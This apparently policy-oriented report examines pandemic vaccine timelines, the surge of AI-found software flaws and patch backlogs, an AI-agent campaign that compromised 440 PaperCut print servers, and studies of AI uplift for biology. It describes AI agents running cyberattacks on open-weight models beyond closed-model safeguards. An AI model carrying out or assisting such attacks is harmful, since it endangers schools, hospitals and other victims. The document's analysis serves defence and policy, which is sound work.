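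Natural disease was the main reason for the public spending. Zika, which accounts for the largest amount, is a mosquito-borne virus that was spreading through the Americas in 2016. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to more research on coronaviruses, and by 2020 Oxford had tested in people a ChAdOx1 vaccine against MERS, another coronavirus. The NIH spent $220 million on an Ebola vaccine in the ten years to 2013. In 2015, during the West African epidemic, American agencies put about $1.1 billion into Ebola countermeasures of all kinds. Governments and charities founded CEPI in 2017, largely because of that epidemic.

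Fear of biological weapons played a smaller part. The Defense Department provided 21% of the pre-pandemic total, and counting all of that money as a response to such weapons overstates their influence. Adding BARDA's money raises the share to 65%. BARDA was created largely because of the anthrax letters, but it spent this money on a natural virus. The letters are also weak evidence about the effects of diffusion, because Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect, had already held the capability for years.

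Some of the private money had nothing to do with epidemics. According to *How Did We Get Here*, the German company CureVac began in 2000 as an attempt to treat cancer with mRNA. Scientists first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people in 2013. The rapid vaccine development of 2020 came after nearly three decades of work, most of which would probably have happened even if no one else had ever learned to make a biological weapon.

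### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

| Milestone | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 10 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna begins human trials | 16 March 2020 | 66 |
| Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their main trials | 27 July 2020 | 199 |
| Britain authorizes the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 327 |
| Britain begins mass vaccination | 8 December 2020 | 333 |
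| About 46% of the world has had two doses | 8 December 2021 | 698 |

Human trials and the review of their results took 261 of the 327 days before authorization, or 80%. They would have taken longer if companies had done one step at a time. The American government committed to buying hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build up production during the trials. It spent $29.2 billion buying mRNA vaccines during the pandemic.

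The mRNA platform may deserve less credit for the speed than it usually gets. China approved a vaccine from the state company Sinopharm on 30 December 2020, four weeks after Britain approved an mRNA vaccine. Sinopharm had used one of the oldest methods, growing the virus and killing it. Money, overlapping steps and many infections had sped up that vaccine too. The mRNA vaccines protected people better, though, and their makers didn't have to grow large amounts of a dangerous virus.

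*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, out of 31.4 million that would have occurred without them. The study covered 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The researchers fitted an epidemic model to each country's deaths, then reran it without vaccines. The 19.8 million figure is based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million.

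Both figures could be too high because the model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. In practice, they would probably have kept more restrictions in place. Even so, the vaccines almost certainly saved many millions of lives.

Their totals also suggest that the slow rollout did more harm than the slow development. About 6.4 million people died before 8 December 2020, and about 11.6 million died in the year after it. Some of the later deaths were unavoidable, since no vaccine is perfect and no health service could reach everybody in a day. But the development delay would have done more harm only if at least 45% of the later deaths would have happened even with instant vaccination.

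However, the two delays add together, as T and u do in the harm model. If the trials had ended three months sooner and the rollout had kept the same pace, everyone would have had the vaccine three months sooner, and many more people in India would have had it before the severe wave of infections there in spring 2021. A month saved in development therefore helps about as much as a month saved in the rollout. There was more time to save in the rollout, because a year after it began more than half the world still hadn't had two doses.

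### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 group of rich democracies endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to respond much faster to the next pandemic threat. It aims to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of drugs and an authorized vaccine within 100 days of identifying the threat. The vaccine only has to be ready for production at scale by then, so a response could meet the target before most people could get a dose.

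Ordinary trials make the 100-day target hard to meet. For the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, the main trial and the review of its results alone took 128 days, even during an enormous epidemic. A faster option is to authorize a vaccine because it produces an immune response already known to be protective. But according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), scientists agree on what that response is for only a few diseases, and they added no new ones in the past year.

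It concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines were further along than drugs or tests, but outside COVID-19 only three vaccine candidates had recently moved into the middle or late stages of human trials. No drugs for H5N1 bird flu were in human trials. Hantaan virus, which causes a dangerous fever with kidney damage, had no approved products and none in human trials.

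A real test came four months later, on 15 May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus. Scientists had identified Bundibugyo in 2007, but it had caused only small outbreaks, and no vaccine against it had been approved.

The platforms saved time. CEPI funded three vaccines within two weeks, and the first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case. Reaching the first volunteers took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic, even though researchers had a head start on a vaccine. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, attribute the speed to earlier investment in platforms and in networks of laboratories, manufacturers and regulators.

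No vaccine had been approved 100 days after the declaration. The first Bundibugyo vaccine uses the same ChAdOx1 platform as Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. It entered efficacy testing on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the outbreak had killed 6,082 people, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026), and had become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

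The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, so vaccine supply was not the immediate problem. The trial offers vaccines to people who have had contact with a patient, so health workers have to find those people first. Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that contact tracing and case reporting were too weak to support an effective rollout. They also said CEPI needed another $128 million to avoid delaying the late trials.

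### Whether the alarm lasts

COVID-19 killed millions and disrupted nearly everyone's life, so it should have produced lasting support for preparedness if any disaster could. But IPPS reports that funding for research on specific diseases was already falling in 2024, by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other dangerous pathogens it tracked. Funding for platforms still grew by 21%, but much of it came from the United States.

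In August 2025, HHS, the American health department, announced that BARDA was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and would start no new ones. The projects included a vaccine against H5N1, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). A few projects in their final stages could continue. IPPS thinks the $500 million probably reflects the maximum value of the contracts, so the actual loss may be smaller.

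Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader platforms. Protection against catching COVID-19 does fade within months, but the vaccines protect much better against severe illness. Watson and colleagues attributed 79% of the deaths prevented to the direct protection of vaccinated people. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one alternative, but these usually take longer to adapt to a new virus.

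The cancellations stem from distrust as well as from people forgetting the danger. The pandemic showed that mRNA vaccines work, but it also led many Americans to distrust them. Other governments cut back to pay for defense. Britain is reducing its foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and France and Germany have moved money from global health research to defense.

Defense budgets may therefore start to fund vaccines. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), written with CEPI and RAND Europe, examines how military and health agencies could work together on the Mission. BioShield is a precedent, having kept buying countermeasures for two decades after an attack that killed five people. Congress set aside ten years of funding at the start, so the program didn't depend on continued public fear.

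Some support has also returned since the Bundibugyo outbreak began. CEPI (2026) reports that in September 2026, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031. That is less than $50 million a year. In the same month, health organizations launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccine, four years after mpox first spread around the world. IPPS is due to close in March 2027.

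### HIV, simultaneous epidemics and unequal supply

Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and there is still no vaccine. Research on an HIV vaccine cost about $15 billion between 2000 and 2019, far more than direct American spending on mRNA vaccines before COVID-19. HIV mutates very quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. People almost never clear the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. A vaccine platform can deliver a viral protein within weeks, but that helps little when nobody knows which protein would work. Drugs can now prevent HIV infection, and the failed vaccine research contributed to the COVID-19 vaccines, but these benefits came decades after the virus was identified.

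A shared platform can also become a bottleneck. In 2025, countries faced outbreaks of mpox, Ebola, Marburg, Rift Valley fever, chikungunya and measles. Most were small enough to handle separately, but vaccines for two simultaneous pandemics would need the same factories, ingredients and trial staff. If factories could make four billion doses a year and each pandemic required four billion, the last people to be vaccinated would wait two years instead of one. Vaccine makers in poorer countries already wait a long time for the enzymes and fats that mRNA vaccines require.

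When supply is short, rich countries usually get vaccines first. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, bought 51% of COVID-19 vaccine doses in advance. By December 2021 they had fully vaccinated about 69% of their people, while low-income countries had reached less than 4%. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 8 million deaths in high-income countries that year and 180,000 in low-income ones. Part of the difference is because people in poor countries are younger on average, and so were less likely to die of COVID-19. But the World Health Organization had set a target of vaccinating 40% of every country's population by the end of 2021, and meeting it would have saved about 200,000 more people in low-income countries.

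## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the defenders' response

A software maker can test a fix without waiting for people to fall ill, and can send it around the world in minutes. If AI speeds up any defense, it should be cyber defense. But someone still has to find the flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, write a patch and install it on every machine that needs it. An organization breached before it installs the patch also has to recover. AI has made finding flaws far faster and has sped up attacks, but there is little sign so far that organizations install patches any faster.

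### Finding flaws

Researchers and companies record publicly known security flaws in a shared catalog. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by July the number was already running more than 46% above forecast. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people using AI to search code.

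Microsoft's count of security advisories rose even more steeply. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already used three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so customers don't have to install 1,415 separate patches.

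Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, though estimates differ. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) put it at 0.23% for January to August. Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first attacked in a given period, however old, by the number published in that period. Google counted only flaws that became public in 2026.

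A falling share is less comforting than it sounds. VulnCheck's figure was 2.7% in late 2023, and it has halved because so many more flaws are now public. An organization's danger depends on how many flaws attackers use, and that number has gone up by every count:

| Who counted | Periods compared | Growth in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 and the six months before | 10% |
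| Talos, from the US government's list | The latest year and the year before | 37% |
| Google | Monthly average for January to August 2026 and for 2025 | 67% |

The government's list has kept growing. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Exploited flaws have therefore increased substantially, but much less than known flaws have.

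It isn't clear whether the flaws AI finds are more dangerous than others. By Google's analysis, half of them let an intruder run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of flaws found by other means. Google's researchers think the difference largely reflects where defenders point their AI tools. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly review (Garrity, 2026), matched 1,061 AI-found flaws against records of attacks. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Fourteen is a small number to draw conclusions from, and many of the AI-found flaws had been public for only a few months.

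Finding a flaw can also alert attackers to it. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days, and five more groups within a week.

### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Zafran, which sells vulnerability management software, that average fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, meaning that the first attack came, on average, before the patch.

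Autonomous AI agents can't explain most of this decline, which began years before any language model could write a working exploit. Mandiant published the negative figure in its 2026 annual report, which covers investigations from 2025. Google did not announce until November 2026, in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks.

An average like this can also mislead, because more use of zero-days can pull it down even if attackers are no quicker to exploit flaws that already have patches. One flaw first exploited a year before its patch appears cancels out 12 flaws first exploited a month after theirs.

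Garrity's figures are more mixed. Among flaws that came under attack in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier periods. That number should have risen sharply if AI were making every attacker much faster.

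Google found that attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-day flaws a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. In May, it reported finding the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had built with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the discovery may have prevented this.

Most of the growth in attacks, however, came from rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", according to researchers quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*. They think AI may be helping attackers turn published fixes and announcements into exploits more quickly. Many of these flaws already had a patch, so the victims' problem was u, the delay before they installed it.

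### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic later admitted more organizations, and in October it merged Glasswing with another access program to create three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

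Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes a ledger of them. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

Far fewer had led to a recorded fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 entries in the ledger:

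| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called these numbers damning. He pointed out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. He argued that checking the reports adds to the work of the maintainers Glasswing was supposed to help. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity.

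Some of this criticism is unfair. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings makes little sense when nobody had yet checked most of them. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, and many of those reports were fairly new. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,096 unfixed reports in the ledger in September, and that number had since more than doubled. But Garrity is right to worry about the older reports. If maintainers had been working through them steadily, the ledger should have gained many more than 15 fixes in two months.

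The ledger also omits many flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, which excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and patched in their own products. Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article came out on 11 November. Its own explanation, given in October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), was that its models were finding flaws much faster than people could check them. In late November it reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The increase from 217 confirmed patches in less than a month may partly reflect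 better record-keeping, and a patch rate of about 12% still leaves a very large backlog.

From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others before publishing them, instead of 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic says that independent rediscovery of flaws is becoming more common, which weakens the case for keeping them secret for 90 days. It will try to supply a patch or workaround with each report, and it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports at once.

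A disclosure deadline helps only if the maintainer can meet it. A large company can probably reassign programmers to fix a serious flaw within 30 days. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library in the evenings may not be able to, and attackers would then learn of the flaw from its publication before users had a patch.

### An attack on 440 print servers

Organizations use PaperCut software to manage printing, and it is common in schools. Its maker published a security advisory on Thursday, 27 August 2026. GreyNoise, a company that observes attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed what happened next.

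On Monday, 31 August, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began working on the flaws with AI agents running on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Just under four hours later, the agents broke into their first real victim, in Australia, and a little over two hours after that they had full control of its network. On Tuesday morning the attacker launched hundreds of agents against a long list of targets. The agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By Wednesday they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, including 204 in education. GreyNoise thinks this concentration reflects who buys PaperCut more than any wish to attack schools.

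In 2023, criminals without agents like these exploited a different PaperCut flaw, starting about five weeks after the patch. In the Kenna Security data, organizations typically took a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines. At that pace, slightly under half would still be exposed after five weeks, but more than 90% would be exposed after four days. Attackers who start after four days can therefore reach about twice as many victims as the same number of attackers starting after five weeks. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, though, and one flaw may have been easier to exploit than the other.

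Speed alone isn't new, since the Slammer worm spread even faster in 2003. But unlike a worm, which does the same thing everywhere, these agents kept adjusting as they went and even found and fixed a bug in their own tools.

The attacker was less successful after the initial break-in, taking passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 victims but gaining full control of only 12 networks. GreyNoise says this was partly because the attacker hadn't yet followed up on most of the others. Ordinary precautions still help, since a commercial web firewall stopped at least one attempt.

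The attacker had also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries. SC Media, citing the security companies GreyNoise and Blackpoint, reports that people seem to have stepped in at several points. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a July case in which the agent acted more independently, choosing its own targets after a single instruction from the operator. That agent, also running on a DeepSeek model, accidentally exposed the entire operation to researchers.

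To recover, the print servers' owners had to do more than install the patch, because stolen passwords still work after patching. They also had to change the passwords and check whether the intruder had left another way in. GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to warn victims. In the networks the agents fully took over, they needed between five minutes and two and a half hours, which is too little time for a school to react if its only technician has gone home for the night.

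### Schools, hospitals and factories

Murphy and Stone call organizations like these "trailing-edge". Such organizations depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheaper, so that small targets become worth attacking, and to make exploits arrive sooner. A neglectful company that catches up with today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow.

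The PaperCut attack fits both predictions. It began on a Monday that was a public holiday in England. An English school that hadn't installed the fix by Friday evening would have had little chance to do so before the mass attack started on Tuesday morning.

Hospitals lag for other reasons, such as medical devices that they can't easily restart or update. Factories and water plants often run equipment built to last for decades. Updating it can mean stopping production, and a faulty patch could damage machinery or hurt someone. Anthropic makes an exception to its new deadlines for cases like these because it accepts that makers of hard-to-update software can't always finish in 30 or 45 days.

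Officials now expect organizations to patch flaws much faster than they usually do. Garrity describes a 2026 directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already using.

AI that finds flaws or writes patches doesn't shorten that delay, and it may lengthen the queue by producing more patches. A more promising remedy is for the supplier to run the software, because it can then patch every customer at once. PaperCut also sells a cloud version, but this attack hit servers that customers ran themselves. Having the supplier run the software works well for printing, but much less well for a scanner or a pump.

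### What early access did and what diffusion did

Part of the defensive progress of 2026 came from Mythos, a model that its developer had kept from spreading, so the spread of AI doesn't account for all of it. Mosk estimated that early access to such a model cut zero-day exploitation by about 70%, by comparing companies that had one with companies that didn't. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner, and the increase in its advisories came two months after Glasswing began. Microsoft also has its own AI tools, so the increase wasn't all due to Mythos, but the company was able to fix many flaws before most attackers had a comparable model.

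Diffusion probably did produce much of the surge in the public catalog. VulnCheck attributes only about 0.5% of the year's entries to Anthropic, and most of the rest come from many researchers and companies using more widely available AI tools. The surge's benefit is harder to judge, because publishing a flaw protects nobody until a patch exists and people install it.

The spread of AI capabilities also seems to have led Anthropic to shorten its deadlines. The company says it did so because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. This is fairly direct evidence that spread speeds up defense, although maintainers have yet to show that they can keep up.

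The PaperCut attacker could use DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had released the weights. American companies' safeguards made no difference to someone using a Chinese model. Open-weight models don't trail the best closed ones by much. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, similarly judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that an open-weight model from June 2026 had about the same hacking ability as a closed model from February.

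The next version, GLM-5.3, came two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of one of Anthropic's models. Its developer, Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks and let selected security companies use the model first. That is enough time to find and report many flaws, but far too little for organizations that take three months to install a patch.

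If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, Toner's adaptation buffer for hacking is about that long. By Anthropic's records, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws it had reported to them seven months after Glasswing began. The buffer looks too short for much of open-source software, though large software companies may be able to use it well.

### A backlog or a lasting advantage?

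Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the world's existing code. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's security president, made a similar forecast in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026). He predicts that, after "a critical window of risk", AI will eventually check code as people write it and make that code harder to exploit than ever. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this hope, since a defender who can search thoroughly enough eventually runs out of flaws to find.

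If they are right, repeated searches of the same program should find fewer and fewer serious flaws, even when the searchers switch to a stronger model. If each new model instead finds thousands of flaws that the previous one missed, the backlog is still far from cleared. Programmers are also still adding flaws in new code. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, three-quarters of its total since the start of 2025, and much of that software is only a few years old.

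A backlog should also shrink at some point. Anthropic's grew for most of 2026, and it would be a good sign if maintainers fixed more flaws than they received new reports of for several months in 2027. The number of confirmed patches is a better measure than the size of the backlog, which would also shrink if old reports were withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

But slow installation of patches could by itself give attackers a lasting advantage, even without an endless supply of undiscovered flaws. If attackers can exploit a newly patched flaw within days while schools take months to install the fix, each new patch puts those schools in danger. Getting better at finding flaws wouldn't solve this, at least until software had so few left that patches became rare.

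The clearest warning would be a year in which the number of newly published flaws leveled off while break-ins at small organizations kept rising, mostly through flaws that already had patches. Google's finding that known flaws drove most of the growth in exploitation is some evidence of this pattern. VulnCheck's steady count of early attacks is evidence against it, but covers only the first half of the year, before the PaperCut campaign and most of the surge. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack is 80 days, so many of the flaws published this autumn won't appear in the attack figures until early 2027.

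## AI-enabled biological threats

Biological attacks are extremely rare, unlike cyberattacks, which defenders can study by the thousands each year. The public evidence on what AI adds to the biological threat therefore comes almost entirely from experiments. Most of these experiments measure "uplift", meaning how much further someone gets with an AI model than with the internet alone.

### Novices with AI models

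In the early experiments, people only wrote plans. RAND had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model from the summer of 2023 and some without. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Soon afterward, OpenAI ran a trial with 100 people and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

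Models then became much better at biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But it was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. The models' safety classifiers were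 off, so they could not have affected the results.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Its results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

The partial results favor AI somewhat. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

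Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), offers another explanation for the trial's result, which some people took as proof that laboratory skill comes from practice and that text can't replace it. In one task, only 29 of the 77 participants with AI ended up using an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. But the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

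AI already helps novices much more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on a range of biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The largest planning study came from Amazon in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people without expertise to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them in biology. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They found material uplift from AI only in the radiological plans, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and a second round of testing showed no material uplift in any field.

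The finding of "no material uplift" could have missed a modest benefit. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with AI and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. The experts also judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans.

Open-weight models have had less thorough public testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, an American company that set out to build open models, describes a planning trial with novices. The trial tested whether Beam helped them more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance, covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with one already available is a reasonable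 way to measure what a release adds. But if every developer does this, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

These trials also recruited novices, so they provide little evidence of how much AI would help someone with a few years of training. Esvelt worried about skilled people, and AI's wrong advice hinders users less when they can recognize it.

### How developers classify their models

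Companies have added safeguards without waiting for a trial to show clear uplift. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025 it began treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the model met this definition. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about one of its models that May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a High rating in biology for all three models in that family, including the cheapest.

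Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These developers acted without casualties to prompt them, which was rare in the history of private invention. Acting was also relatively easy, since a company can add a filter to its own product in weeks, but that filter has no effect on models people have already downloaded from other developers.

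### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening is the biological defense most like a software patch because it can be repaired quickly, as it was after Microsoft's discovery. The difficulty is getting every DNA maker to use it.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check both orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA in customers' own laboratories may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized.

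The earlier American rules relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test both the software and the suppliers. These tests could make up for the shortage of real attackers, because suppliers can learn about their mistakes from them.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare American policy with efforts elsewhere:

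| Place | Status | Who it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In full force from October 2027 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | All suppliers and users | None, because it is voluntary |

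The British guidance is fairly demanding as written. It asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

The American policy leaves out private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases. If funded customers buy about as much as others do, the policy directly covers between 23% and 30% of the world market. It could indirectly cover more, because a company that wants American researchers as customers may find it simplest to screen everybody. The policy doesn't require this, however, and NTI points out that a supplier with only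 private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Partial screening of DNA orders protects people less than partial vaccination does. Vaccinating 80% of people protects most of those who get the vaccine and some who don't, but if 80% of DNA makers screen, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set two targets for 2030 that together address this. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and it wants to make it hard for outsiders to identify the rest. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), which sets out these targets, also acknowledges that screening may become less robust than hoped as technology changes.

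Legislation could close the gap for private buyers. Bills in both chambers of the US Congress have bipartisan support, and major DNA makers have endorsed rules for the whole American market, partly because careful companies now compete with careless ones. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed. They attribute the increase partly to COVID-19 and partly to AI, so the spread of AI capabilities has probably sped up rule-making. But the rules have still come slowly. In 2006, an advisory board recommended government attention to DNA orders, and the new policy won't be in full force until 2027.

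### Where AI saves defenders time

If a dangerous pathogen gets past these controls, defenders have to detect it, then design, test, make and distribute a countermeasure. AI can shorten some of these steps much more than others.

Detecting outbreaks is a promising use of AI, because a model can sort through hospital reports and genetic data far faster than people can. But someone has to collect the samples first, and health officials have to act on a warning. Better analysis alone could not have fixed the weak case reporting and contact tracing in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak.

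Design has probably gained the most from AI. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which had usually required specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, although specialized models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' summary of a Nature news report.

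Binding to a target is only the start of making a medicine. An antiviral protein must also stop the virus from infecting cells, last long enough in the body and not harm the patient. Manufacturers must be able to produce it in bulk. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval.

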